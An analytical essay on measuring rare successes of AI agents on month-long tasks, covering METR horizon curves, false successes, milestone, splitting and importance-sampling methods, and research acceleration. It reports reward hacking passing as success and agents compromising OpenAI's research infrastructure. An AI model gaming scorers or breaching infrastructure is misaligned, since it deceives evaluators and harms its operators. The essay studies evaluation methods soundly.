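### Eleven other curves

In the same note for METR, Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for a small chance of failing even the easiest task. Another minimises squared error instead of log loss, so that a surprising failure counts for less. Several assume no formula, and one of these takes a rolling average of success over tasks within a factor of two in length.

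Barry compared the curves by removing one task family at a time, refitting each curve and predicting the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents had the lowest error on both measures. He had arrived at this curve after finding that predictions kept improving as he moved each agent's slope closer to the average. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicts better, so there is good reason to distrust the unusually shallow slope of any single agent, including the 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6.

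But neither comparison tests the tail. The task families the analysts removed contained tasks as varied in length as those in the families they kept, so a curve scored well if it was accurate between a few seconds and 30 hours. A test of extrapolation would remove all the longest tasks and predict results on them from results on the shorter ones.

Some of the alternatives would make strange predictions about long tasks, and the rolling average makes none, because there are no results to average. Barry included a curve based on the Cauchy distribution because its thick tails allow for failures on easy tasks. The curve is symmetrical, so its tail is equally thick for long tasks. If it had a 12-hour horizon and were as steep there as the log-logistic curve with β = 1, it would predict 8% success on year-long tasks and a 1% horizon longer than the age of the universe.

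### Errors in human times

Barry measured the error in human timings using tasks that several people had completed, and the error in researchers' estimates of task length using tasks that someone later completed. The test of estimates cannot include tasks that no human finished, and estimates for those may well be worse.

Errors in recorded task length flatten the fitted curve because they group together tasks whose true lengths differ. To estimate this effect, Barry used simulation-extrapolation. He added random errors of various sizes to the recorded times, refitted the curve to 200 altered datasets at each size, and extended the trend back to zero error. This lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised that of its 80% horizon by 9%. With the shared slope, the 50% estimate fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the two fits gave similar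 50% horizons after the adjustment.

Barry warned against relying on the exact figures. When he added about as much error as the data already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. A cruder check, which treated all tasks longer than eight hours as eight-hour tasks, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. This adjustment does not account for any bias from how METR assigned tasks. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and we can't detect this from the public data.

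### The influence of a few public tasks

Only 34 of the suite's 228 tasks are public, and excluding them changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped much more, mainly because of four RE-Bench tasks on which it succeeded in 86–100% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50%. Barry thought the improvement looked legitimate and that it illustrated how much a few tasks can change the result.

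The table shows what these choices imply for the tail. The 50% horizons come from Barry's note, and the 80% horizons are either taken from it or calculated from its percentages. The other columns are calculated from each pair of horizons using METR's log-logistic formula.

| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 160 hours | Success at 2,000 hours | 1% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
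| All tasks | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 18% | 5% | 27,000 hours |
| All tasks, no failures under 15 minutes | 9 h | just over 2 h | 6% | 0.5% | 1,000 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 12% | 2.5% | 8,400 hours |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 9% | 1.3% | 2,900 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 5% | 0.7% | 1,300 hours |

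All five rows use the same family of curves and nearly the same data. Their 50% horizons differ by a factor of up to about two, their success rates on year-long tasks by a factor of up to nine, and their 1% horizons by a factor of up to 27.

### From 5.3 hours to 66

METR's published confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wider than the differences between these fits. Cotra gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new suite at random from the existing one, choosing task families, then tasks within them, then runs, with repeats allowed. It then refits the curve, repeats this many times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. If a draw includes few of the long tasks that the agent failed, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until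 well beyond 30 hours.

The next table converts the two ends of the interval into success rates, keeping the shape of each curve fixed.

| Human time of task | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Weibull, κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 31% to 85% | 29% to 81% |
| 160 hours | 3% to 29% | 0.05% to 28% |
| 2,000 hours | 0.3% to 3% | effectively zero to 0.05% |

On a 12-hour task, the predicted success rates at the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of less than three on either curve. On a month-long task, they differ by a factor of nine on the log-logistic curve and about 500 on the Weibull. The earlier range of 1% to 7% assumed that the agent's horizon was exactly 12 hours. For a real agent whose horizon METR has measured this imprecisely, the range is roughly 0.05% to 29%.

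This still leaves out uncertainty in the slope. The random draws that produce a high 50% horizon often also produce a shallow slope, which raises the predicted tail further. An evaluator with METR's data could calculate the success rate at 160 hours for every draw and report the range.

### False successes

Every estimate so far assumes that a recorded success is real. Suppose an agent genuinely completes a proportion p of its runs, and the scoring program wrongly passes a proportion f of the rest. The recorded success rate is then

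p + (1 − p)f

Suppose the agent's true success rate, p, is 0.5%, and the test suite wrongly passes a fraction f = 1% of failed runs. In 10,000 runs the agent succeeds 50 times and fails 9,950 times, and the test suite passes about 100 of the failures. The recorded success rate is 1.5%, three times the true one, and about two-thirds of the recorded successes are false.

If an evaluator records a success rate of 1.5% but knows only that f is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, and more runs would not narrow that range.

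False successes could also make an extremely thin tail look thick. As tasks get longer, the recorded success rate stops falling once it reaches f, the share of failures scored as successes. An agent that follows the Weibull curve with κ = 0.7 and a 12-hour horizon would essentially never complete a year-long task, but with f = 1% it would appear to complete 1% of them. That is more than the 0.6% predicted by the log-logistic curve with β = 1 and the same horizon.

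Some false successes come from cheating, which evaluators call reward hacking, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR normally searches for suspicious runs by hand, by keyword and with language models. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores as needed. Estimates of rare successes depend on how many hacks get past this review, which an overall cheating rate does not measure.

Rare successes are practical to check because there are few of them. In the example, reviewers could read all 150 or so recorded successes without looking at the other 9,850 runs. If they caught nine in ten of the false ones, about 60 successes would remain, ten of them false. The estimate would then be 20% above the true rate instead of three times the true rate.

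### Broken and impossible tasks

A test suite can also understate the success rate, because some tasks are impossible or their scoring programs reject correct work. If one task in ten is broken in this way at every length, a true success rate of 50% is measured as 45%, and a true rate of 0.5% as 0.45%. Broken tasks therefore distort a directly measured rare success rate much less than false successes do.

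Broken tasks cause more error through the fitted curve. An impossible two-minute task counts as a failure on easy work, which makes the curve shallower and raises its predictions for month-long tasks. METR gives this problem as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon, since a few broken tasks could badly distort that estimate.

Long tasks are also more likely to be broken without anyone noticing. A task is known to be possible once a person has completed it, but METR's researchers estimate the length of some tasks because nobody who tried them succeeded, so there may be no proof that these can be done. If half of the month-long tasks in a future suite were impossible, the measured success rate would be half the rate on the possible ones. An agent can also fail a possible task because it reaches its limit on time or text, so METR checks whether each model's text limit was high enough.

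Evaluators could estimate f by deliberately including tasks known to be impossible, since any recorded success on them is false. This estimate might be too high, because an agent that can't find an honest solution has more reason to look for a dishonest one.

### A test on weaker models

Researchers can see how success falls far beyond an agent's horizon without month-long tasks by testing agents with short horizons. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus have 50% horizons of about four minutes, so a task of 6 hours 40 minutes is about 100 times as long as their horizons, and the 30-hour tasks are about 450 times as long. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a task 100 times as long would take 1,200 hours.

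A 160-hour task is 13.3 times as long as a 12-hour horizon. For a model with a four-minute horizon, the equivalent task takes a person 53 minutes. Suppose such a model makes six attempts at each of 50 tasks of that length, for 300 runs in total. The log-logistic curve with β = 1 predicts about 21 successes, the Weibull curve with κ = 0.7 about four, and a constant hazard almost certainly none. Such results could separate the curves, although six runs of one task provide less information than runs of six different tasks. At 100 times the horizon, the log-logistic curve predicts about three successes in 300 runs, while the Weibull curve predicts a chance of success of about three in a hundred million per run.

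To make this a fair test, an analyst would fit the curve without the longer tasks and then predict the results on them. METR publishes its raw results and code, and Barry's note includes fitted curves for 20 models, starting with GPT-4. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of predicted and observed success rates this far beyond the horizon.

One difficulty with such a comparison is that a 53-minute task may be only a little harder for AIs than a four-minute one, because difficulty for AIs barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Using a model with a one-hour horizon would avoid that range. But for that model, the equivalent of a month-long task would take 13 hours, and METR has few tasks that long and less reliable human times for them.

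Weak and strong agents may also fail for different reasons. GPT-4 might lose track of an hour-long programming task, while a current agent might fail a month-long project by choosing the wrong approach at the start. So if the log-logistic curve predicted GPT-4's rare successes correctly, that would be only moderate evidence that it works for newer agents, but there would be little reason to trust the curve for newer agents if it were wrong by a factor of ten for GPT-4.

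False successes could spoil this test as well. In 300 runs at 100 times the horizon, the log-logistic curve predicts about three genuine successes, and a scoring program that wrongly passes 1% of failures would add about three false ones. Someone would have to read the records of all the apparent successes, but there would be only about six.

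## How can a success rate near zero be measured directly?

The fitted curves leave the success rate on month-long tasks uncertain by a factor of several hundred. An alternative is to run the agent on such tasks and count its successes.

### Counting

Suppose an agent fails in all n of n independent runs. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of p at which such a record would still occur 5% of the time:

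(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After 50 runs without a success, the bound is 5.8%, so the agent could still have a success rate of one in 20. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. The bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of runs.

Estimating a rate takes more runs than bounding it, because the relative error of a count is about one divided by the square root of the number of successes. Ten successes give an error of about 32%, and 100 give 10%. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) calculates that a robot that fails in about 0.036% of its runs needs about 2,800 runs on average to produce one failure and about 280,000 to produce 100.

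These formulas require independent runs. Fresh attempts at a single task are close to independent if the evaluator only wants the success rate on that task. If the evaluator wants the rate for a whole class of tasks, each repeated run of the same task adds less information than the one before. Suppose success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution with a + b = 1, as in the earlier example with a 2% average. When the average is that low, the second run of a task provides about half as much evidence as the first, and the third provides about a third as much. Six runs of one task therefore provide about as much evidence as 2.5 runs of different tasks, and 100 runs provide about as much as five.

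The table shows the 95% upper bound after 300 runs without a success.

| How the 300 runs are divided | Runs independent | Beta distribution | Runs of a task always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, one run each | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50 tasks, six runs each | 1.0% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| 3 tasks, 100 runs each | 1.0% | 19% | 63% |

We therefore need about 300 different tasks to get a 1% bound that doesn't depend on how tasks vary. If one person completes each month-long task to time it, that is about 24 working years of skilled labour. A 0.1% bound would take 240 years. The agent's runs could be cheaper than this labour. At an assumed $1,000 per run, 300 runs would cost $300,000, and they could all happen at once.

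### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two cheaper methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The first, the milestone method, divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it completes that stage. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product

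P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × …

If an agent completes each of a task's four equal-length stages 10% of the time, its overall success rate is one in 10,000, and 100 full runs would almost certainly produce no successes. Running each stage 100 times would use at most about as much compute as 100 full runs, and would produce around ten successes per stage. Multiplying the four estimated stage rates would then give an overall estimate with a relative error of about 64%. Reaching the same precision by counting successes in full runs would take about 24,000 runs.

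Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, proved that n runs per stage never give a noisier estimate than n full runs, provided the stages really do multiply. (Their proof leaves out some small terms in the variance of a product, but the result still holds with them included.)

They then tested the method on ten short tasks, such as debugging a script or following clues through a set of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones, and the agents used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each task, they compared 100 full runs with 100 runs per milestone, starting each later stage from one of the agent's own successful runs of the previous stage. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one of the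 ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside the interval on seven of the ten.

The errors were mostly underestimates. The method gave 39% for the folder task, which the agent completed in 79% of full runs. For the hardest task, modifying a program twice, it gave 0.1% with an upper limit of 0.3%, but the agent succeeded in three of 100 full runs. Agents often reached the right answer by skipping a milestone or taking another route, and the product excludes those successes. A month-long project usually has many more possible routes than these tasks did.

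Prepared starting points can also cause an overestimate, so the milestone estimate is not a reliable lower bound either. On the hardest task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first stage, and their solutions were poor. When the team started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, the model also made fewer mistakes after restarting from a correct intermediate value.

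### Charging for an expert's help

The second method, expert best-of-N, is for stages that the agent never completes. At each step the agent proposes N actions, and the evaluator ranks them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks the i-th action, the evaluator multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

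Expert best-of-N halves the estimated success rate at every step, even for a perfect agent. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task in which the agent submits 1 and then keeps doubling it, for eight submissions in all. The agent succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the method gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is 1/2 to the eighth power. On a task about quantities of freon, the estimate was 0.2% when the true rate was 91%. The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates.

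No correction can fix this penalty. If an evaluator adds trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", the true success rate barely changes, but the estimate halves with each added step. With enough of these steps, the easy task gets the same estimate as a hard one. It would be better to multiply the estimate by the share of the N proposals that make progress, but the expert would have to judge all of them and might wrongly reject a proposal that the agent could have recovered from.

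### What a record of failed stages can show

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) presents a more rigorous successor to the milestone method. It covers what an evaluator can conclude when the agent fails every run of every stage and somebody later makes many attempts at the whole task.

They reanalysed one of Phuong's tasks, reimplementing a research paper, which had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unassisted runs at every milestone, or 40 times per model. At 97.5% confidence, 40 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each milestone, and therefore with an overall rate of up to 0.088^4, or about one in 17,000. With 40 failed runs of the full task instead, the upper bound on the overall rate would have been 8.8%.

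The risk from many attempts depends on what a failure destroys. Let p be the success rate at each of k stages, and let B be the total number of attempts at individual stages. When success is rare, the chance of completing the task is about

- B × p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start
- (B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps every stage it has completed.

With the Gemini record, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 stage attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only for up to ten if the agent keeps its progress. To certify that a million stage attempts have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of completing a four-stage task, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test runs if failures erase progress and 16 million if they don't. Software projects are often closer to the second case, because a team can save tested code and restart from it.

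All these figures rest on the assumption that success at one stage doesn't make success at the next more likely than the tests showed. Suppose an agent has the skills needed for every stage of one task in ten, and for no stage of the others. Its average success rate at each stage is 10%, so multiplying the rates for four stages gives one in 10,000, but the agent actually completes one task in ten. Evaluators can avoid this error by multiplying the rates within each task before averaging across tasks. The error is harder to avoid when the common cause varies between runs of the same task, such as whether the agent chose a good design on the first day. As Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note, if the stages may depend on each other in any way, testing them separately has no advantage over testing the whole task.

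### Borrowing from rare-event simulation

Højmark and colleagues recommended using the methods that engineers and physicists use to simulate rare events. Researchers have since applied two of these methods to language models.

Adaptive multilevel splitting is one way to measure such a rate. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) applies it to pricing financial derivatives. The evaluator starts many runs, scores how far each has progressed, discards the worst and replaces them with copies of runs that got further. The copies then continue separately. Repeating this moves the group towards the rare event, and the product of the fractions that survived each round estimates the event's probability. The method resembles milestone methods, but the data determine the checkpoints and every starting point comes from the agent's own runs.

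Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted splitting to transformers with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search over inputs often found no examples and estimated exactly zero. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest alternative on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, a method that tended to overestimate could do better. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities may have good reason to prefer overestimates.

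The other method is importance sampling, in which the evaluator samples from an altered model that produces the rare event more often. The evaluator then weights each event by the original model's probability of writing the same text, divided by the altered model's probability. Expert best-of-N is a crude version of this, with 1/(i(i + 1)) in place of the correct ratio. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made models more willing to give harmful answers and matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including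 the compute used to train the altered model.

Long agent runs cause problems for both methods. In importance sampling, the weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If each ratio is typically 5% above or below 1, at random, the weight varies by a factor of about 1.6 after 100 tokens and about seven million after 100,000. A few runs would then dominate the estimate. The evaluator also needs an altered agent that completes the project more often, and giving a model a skill it lacks is much harder than making it less likely to refuse a request.

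Splitting avoids the weights but requires a way to score unfinished work. The ideal score would be the probability of eventual success from the current state. As Yang and colleagues point out, calculating this probability at the start of a run is the original problem. Training a second model to predict it would require examples of success, which the evaluator doesn't have.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

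Extreme-value methods predict the largest value in a big sample from the largest values in a small one. Hydrologists use them to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to forecast whether a model that behaves well on a thousand test prompts will misbehave on any of a hundred thousand.

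The method first estimates, for each prompt, the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour. It then converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that exceed each score. The points should fall roughly on a straight line, which is extended to forecast rarer prompts. A straight line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst prompt in ten has p = 0.0001% and the worst in a hundred has p = 0.1%, then −log p has halved. Halving it again gives a forecast of about 3% for the worst prompt in a thousand, and halving it once more gives about 18% for the worst in ten thousand.

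Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

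Later evidence is less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. They say an accurate forecast requires that the line stay straight far beyond the test data and that the test set include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst results. Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which doesn't help measure an agent that hasn't had this training.

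An evaluator could apply the method to long tasks by replacing prompts with tasks and p with the agent's success rate on each task. Success rates on 100 month-long tasks might then forecast the highest success rate among 10,000 such tasks. That would help judge whether an agent can complete at least one project of that length. It wouldn't give the average success rate or extend results from 30-hour tasks to 160-hour ones.

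Nobody appears to have tested this on long agent runs, and there are reasons to expect it to work less well there. Jones and colleagues could usually read p directly from the model's word probabilities. Measuring an agent's success rate on a project requires repeated runs, and a task with a 0.1% success rate will usually produce no successes in 100 runs. Ten thousand runs, 100 on each of 100 tasks, might still leave fewer than ten tasks with a usable score. The second condition is also doubtful. If agents are unusually good at precisely specified software, such as compilers, and the 100 tasks include no software of that kind, the forecast will be too low.

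An evaluator could instead score each run by how many hours' worth of human work the agent completed before failing. But fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of runs surviving, plotted against hours, assumes that surviving runs have the same chance of failing in every hour, as in Ord's original constant-hazard model. Using extreme-value theory this way would bring back an assumption that METR's results count against.

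### How the methods compare with curve fitting

| Method | Likely bias | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted success curve | Either direction, by orders of magnitude on very long tasks | Little beyond existing tests | The curve keeps its shape beyond the longest tasks |
| Counting | None if scoring is correct | Hundreds of long tasks | The tasks represent their class |
| Milestones | Usually too low, sometimes too high | Dividing tasks into stages and preparing starting points | There is one route, and stage success rates multiply |
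| Expert best-of-N | Far too low | An expert's judgment at every step | A fixed charge reflects the help given |
| Splitting | Small in theory | Many partial runs | A score can rank unfinished work |
| Importance sampling | Small in theory, often too low in practice | Building an altered agent and reading its token probabilities | The altered agent succeeds in the same ways as the original |
| Extreme-value forecast | Too low if the sample lacks a rare kind of easy task | Many runs of many tasks | The tail is straight and the sample representative |

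Counting successes is expensive but feasible when the success rate on month-long tasks is about 1% or more, and it requires weaker assumptions than the alternatives. Counting becomes impractical below about 0.1%, and every alternative relies on an assumption that evaluators have not tested on long projects. Using milestones is the most practical alternative, because evaluators can check the milestones against full runs on easier tasks.

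### A combined design

An evaluator could use the methods to check one another. Suppose the agent has a 12-hour horizon and the budget allows 300 runs of month-long tasks. Before starting these runs, the evaluator would fit curves to the results on shorter tasks and record how many successes each curve predicts. The predictions would range from about 21 successes on the log-logistic curve with β = 1 to almost certainly none under a constant hazard.

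Spreading 300 runs over more tasks makes the estimate more precise. If the log-logistic curve is right and the hazard is constant within each task, 15 runs on each of 20 tasks would estimate the 7% success rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The error would fall to 2 points with three runs on each of 100 tasks, and to 1.5 with a single run on each of 300 tasks. Three runs per task is a reasonable compromise, since the evaluator needs some repetition to learn how much tasks differ. Timing one person on each of the 100 tasks would still take eight working years.

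The evaluator would also choose several checkpoints per task in advance and record which ones each run passed. A run would count as a success if its final result was correct, whether or not it passed the checkpoints. Additional runs could start from states the agent itself had reached. On tasks of 10 to 30 hours, where full successes are common enough to count, the evaluator could compare the milestone estimate with the true rate. If the estimate was three times too low there, it would probably be too low on month-long tasks too, though perhaps by a different factor. Giving the agent some early stages as separate short tasks would also test the prefix assumption.

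The evaluator could use any remaining money for a second round of runs, concentrated on the tasks with the fewest successes, as Kazdan and colleagues did for short problems. Their beta-binomial fit allows for unequal numbers of runs per task. The evaluator should fix the rule for choosing the tasks and the number of runs before the first results arrive, because a confidence bound calculated for one plan doesn't hold if the plan is changed after seeing the data.

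People would then read the full record of every apparent success, looking for cheating and scoring errors. They would also check a random sample of failures for correct work that the scoring program rejected.

If all 300 runs failed, the evaluator could report an upper bound of 1.6% under the beta distribution, or 3% without any assumption about how similar the outcomes of runs on the same task are. The 1% bound from the simple formula would be too low. A milestone estimate might be much lower, and the evaluator should report it separately, along with how well the method predicted full successes on the shorter tasks.

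## What would rare successes mean for autonomous AI research?

A research laboratory has little use for an agent that completes a month-long project once in a hundred attempts, unless it can run hundreds of attempts and discard the failures. If that works, AI research could speed up well before agents are reliable. Faster research is a safety concern because dangerous abilities would arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them, and because each better model could help build the next. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

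Rare successes can have this effect only if a laboratory can afford very many attempts and someone can pick out the good results with less labour than those results save. The good results must also add up to faster progress.

### Can a laboratory afford the attempts?

A leading laboratory could probably make a thousand attempts at month-long projects. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of AI, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour by mid-August. The figure measures running time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output. At that ratio, an organisation of 1,000 people would run agents for a total of 3,100 eight-hour workdays each day. If each attempt ran day and night for three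 days, a thousand attempts would take about as much agent time as the organisation normally uses in three days.

The price of a rare success is high but not prohibitive. At an assumed $1,000 per attempt and a 1% success rate, each success costs $100,000 on average, about six times the cost of paying an expert $100 an hour for 160 hours. A laboratory might still pay this if it couldn't hire enough experts or wanted the result within days. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day in mid-August, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. By November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

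Failed attempts can do harm as well as cost money. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. If each unattended attempt had a 0.1% chance of causing a serious incident, a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

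### Finding ten good results among a thousand

Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 attempts at month-long projects and 1% succeed. If an expert spends eight hours reviewing each attempt, the review takes 8,000 hours, or 50 person-months. The ten successes are worth at most ten person-months of work, so the reviewers would have achieved more by doing the projects themselves.

An automatic check can reverse this. If it passes every genuine success and wrongly passes 1% of the 990 failures, about 20 results remain, and reviewing them takes 160 hours, or one person-month. The table shows how review time depends on the check's quality.

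| Share of failures the check wrongly passes | Results left to review | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic check | 1,000 | 50 person-months |
| 20% | 208 | 10 person-months |
| 5% | 60 | 3 person-months |
| 1% | 20 | 1 person-month |
| 0.1% | 11 | about half a person-month |

The check saves labour if it wrongly passes fewer than about 19% of failures, and ordinary software tests may not be that accurate. If an agent's code passes the tests 60% of the time and human maintainers would reject half of what passes, roughly the share METR found for SWE-bench, then the tests wrongly pass 30 of every 70 failures, or 43%. At that rate, people would have to review about 435 of the thousand results, which would take 22 person-months. The tests would probably catch a larger share of failed month-long projects, which have more parts that can visibly break.

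The figure of ten person-months also assumes ten different projects. If all the attempts go to one project, nine of the successes are duplicates. The laboratory can then stop at the first genuine success, after an average of two reviews with the 1% check or about 100 without a check. If each attempt goes to a different project, there are no duplicates, but the agent succeeds mostly on the projects that are easiest for it, and the laboratory can't choose which those are.

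### Research that a program can check

Mathematics has the best checks, because mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A laboratory could then reject any number of failed proofs using only computing time.

A checked proof is weaker evidence that agents can do such work alone, since a mathematician may have guided the agent. A proof also doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. And open problems in mathematics are usually stated precisely, whereas researchers often have to decide what to work on.

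Some AI research is nearly as easy to check. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make training code run faster, and it can measure the result by timing the code. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with the then-unreleased Mythos Preview in April 2026. On a problem like this, a lab can run many attempts and keep the fastest program that still produces the right output.

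No such program exists for judging a new evaluation. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but this doesn't rule out rare successes. If they had scored 50 designs and found none useful, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%. At a 1% rate, they would have to read about 100 designs to find a useful one, and models that score arguments worse than people do are poorly suited to doing this reading for them. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Success rates on such work may therefore rise more slowly.

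Without an automatic check, helping each agent is likely to be better than running more agents. Suppose eight hours of human guidance raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, and reviewing each result takes another eight hours. Each success then takes 53 hours of human time, compared with 800 hours for unaided attempts. With the automatic check that wrongly passes 1% of failures, unaided attempts would take 16 hours of human time per success. Mass sampling therefore suits a narrow class of research, in which computing is plentiful and a program can check whether an answer is good.

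### How agents do on OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's researchers often guide their agents. In its September report, OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that it estimated would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

Agents are succeeding without help more often. OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents finished, unassisted, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied greatly with the type of work. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

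If we assume the 46% success rate applies to 2.8-hour tasks (the midpoint of two and four hours on a logarithmic scale), the 50% horizon is about 2.4 hours. A log-logistic curve with β = 1 then predicts that the agents would complete 1.5% of month-long projects unassisted. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.7 predicts about one in 500,000. In a thousand attempts, the laboratory would get about 15 successes on the log-logistic curve and almost certainly none on the Weibull.

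We can't tell from OpenAI's records which is closer. For the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This probably removed much of the work that needs judgment. The success chart also omitted points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so very long tasks would drop out if researchers seldom delegated them. Researchers have little reason to give an agent a month-long project they expect it to fail, so even a laboratory with millions of agent sessions may have almost no data on such projects.

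### Do benchmarks overstate real work?

A 2.4-hour horizon is far below the work week that journalists report for GPT-6 Astra on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this gap discredits forecasts based on benchmark horizons. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style 80% horizons and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

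Naam also finds that the gap is widening. His benchmark-based estimate for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's in-house work, which works out to about 12 minutes. He attributes the difference mainly to how messy real work is. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can score as a success or failure, and few tasks inside a company can be scored that way.

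In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that the index may not be the best measure of ability. This is a serious problem for the 26.7-hour figure. Nobody has measured an agent completing 80% of 27-hour tasks, METR considers even 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier suite, and 80% horizons are more sensitive to the choice of curve.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic said Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But it didn't report how long those tasks take humans, so the figure can't be converted into a time horizon. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published the same kind of detail as OpenAI, and he calls on it to do so.

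The remaining objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. This affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks can't be done and β = 1 for the rest. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones, so the measured 80% horizon is a quarter of the true one, while the measured 50% horizon is 70% of the true one. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Naam's ratios at 80% therefore probably exaggerate the gap.

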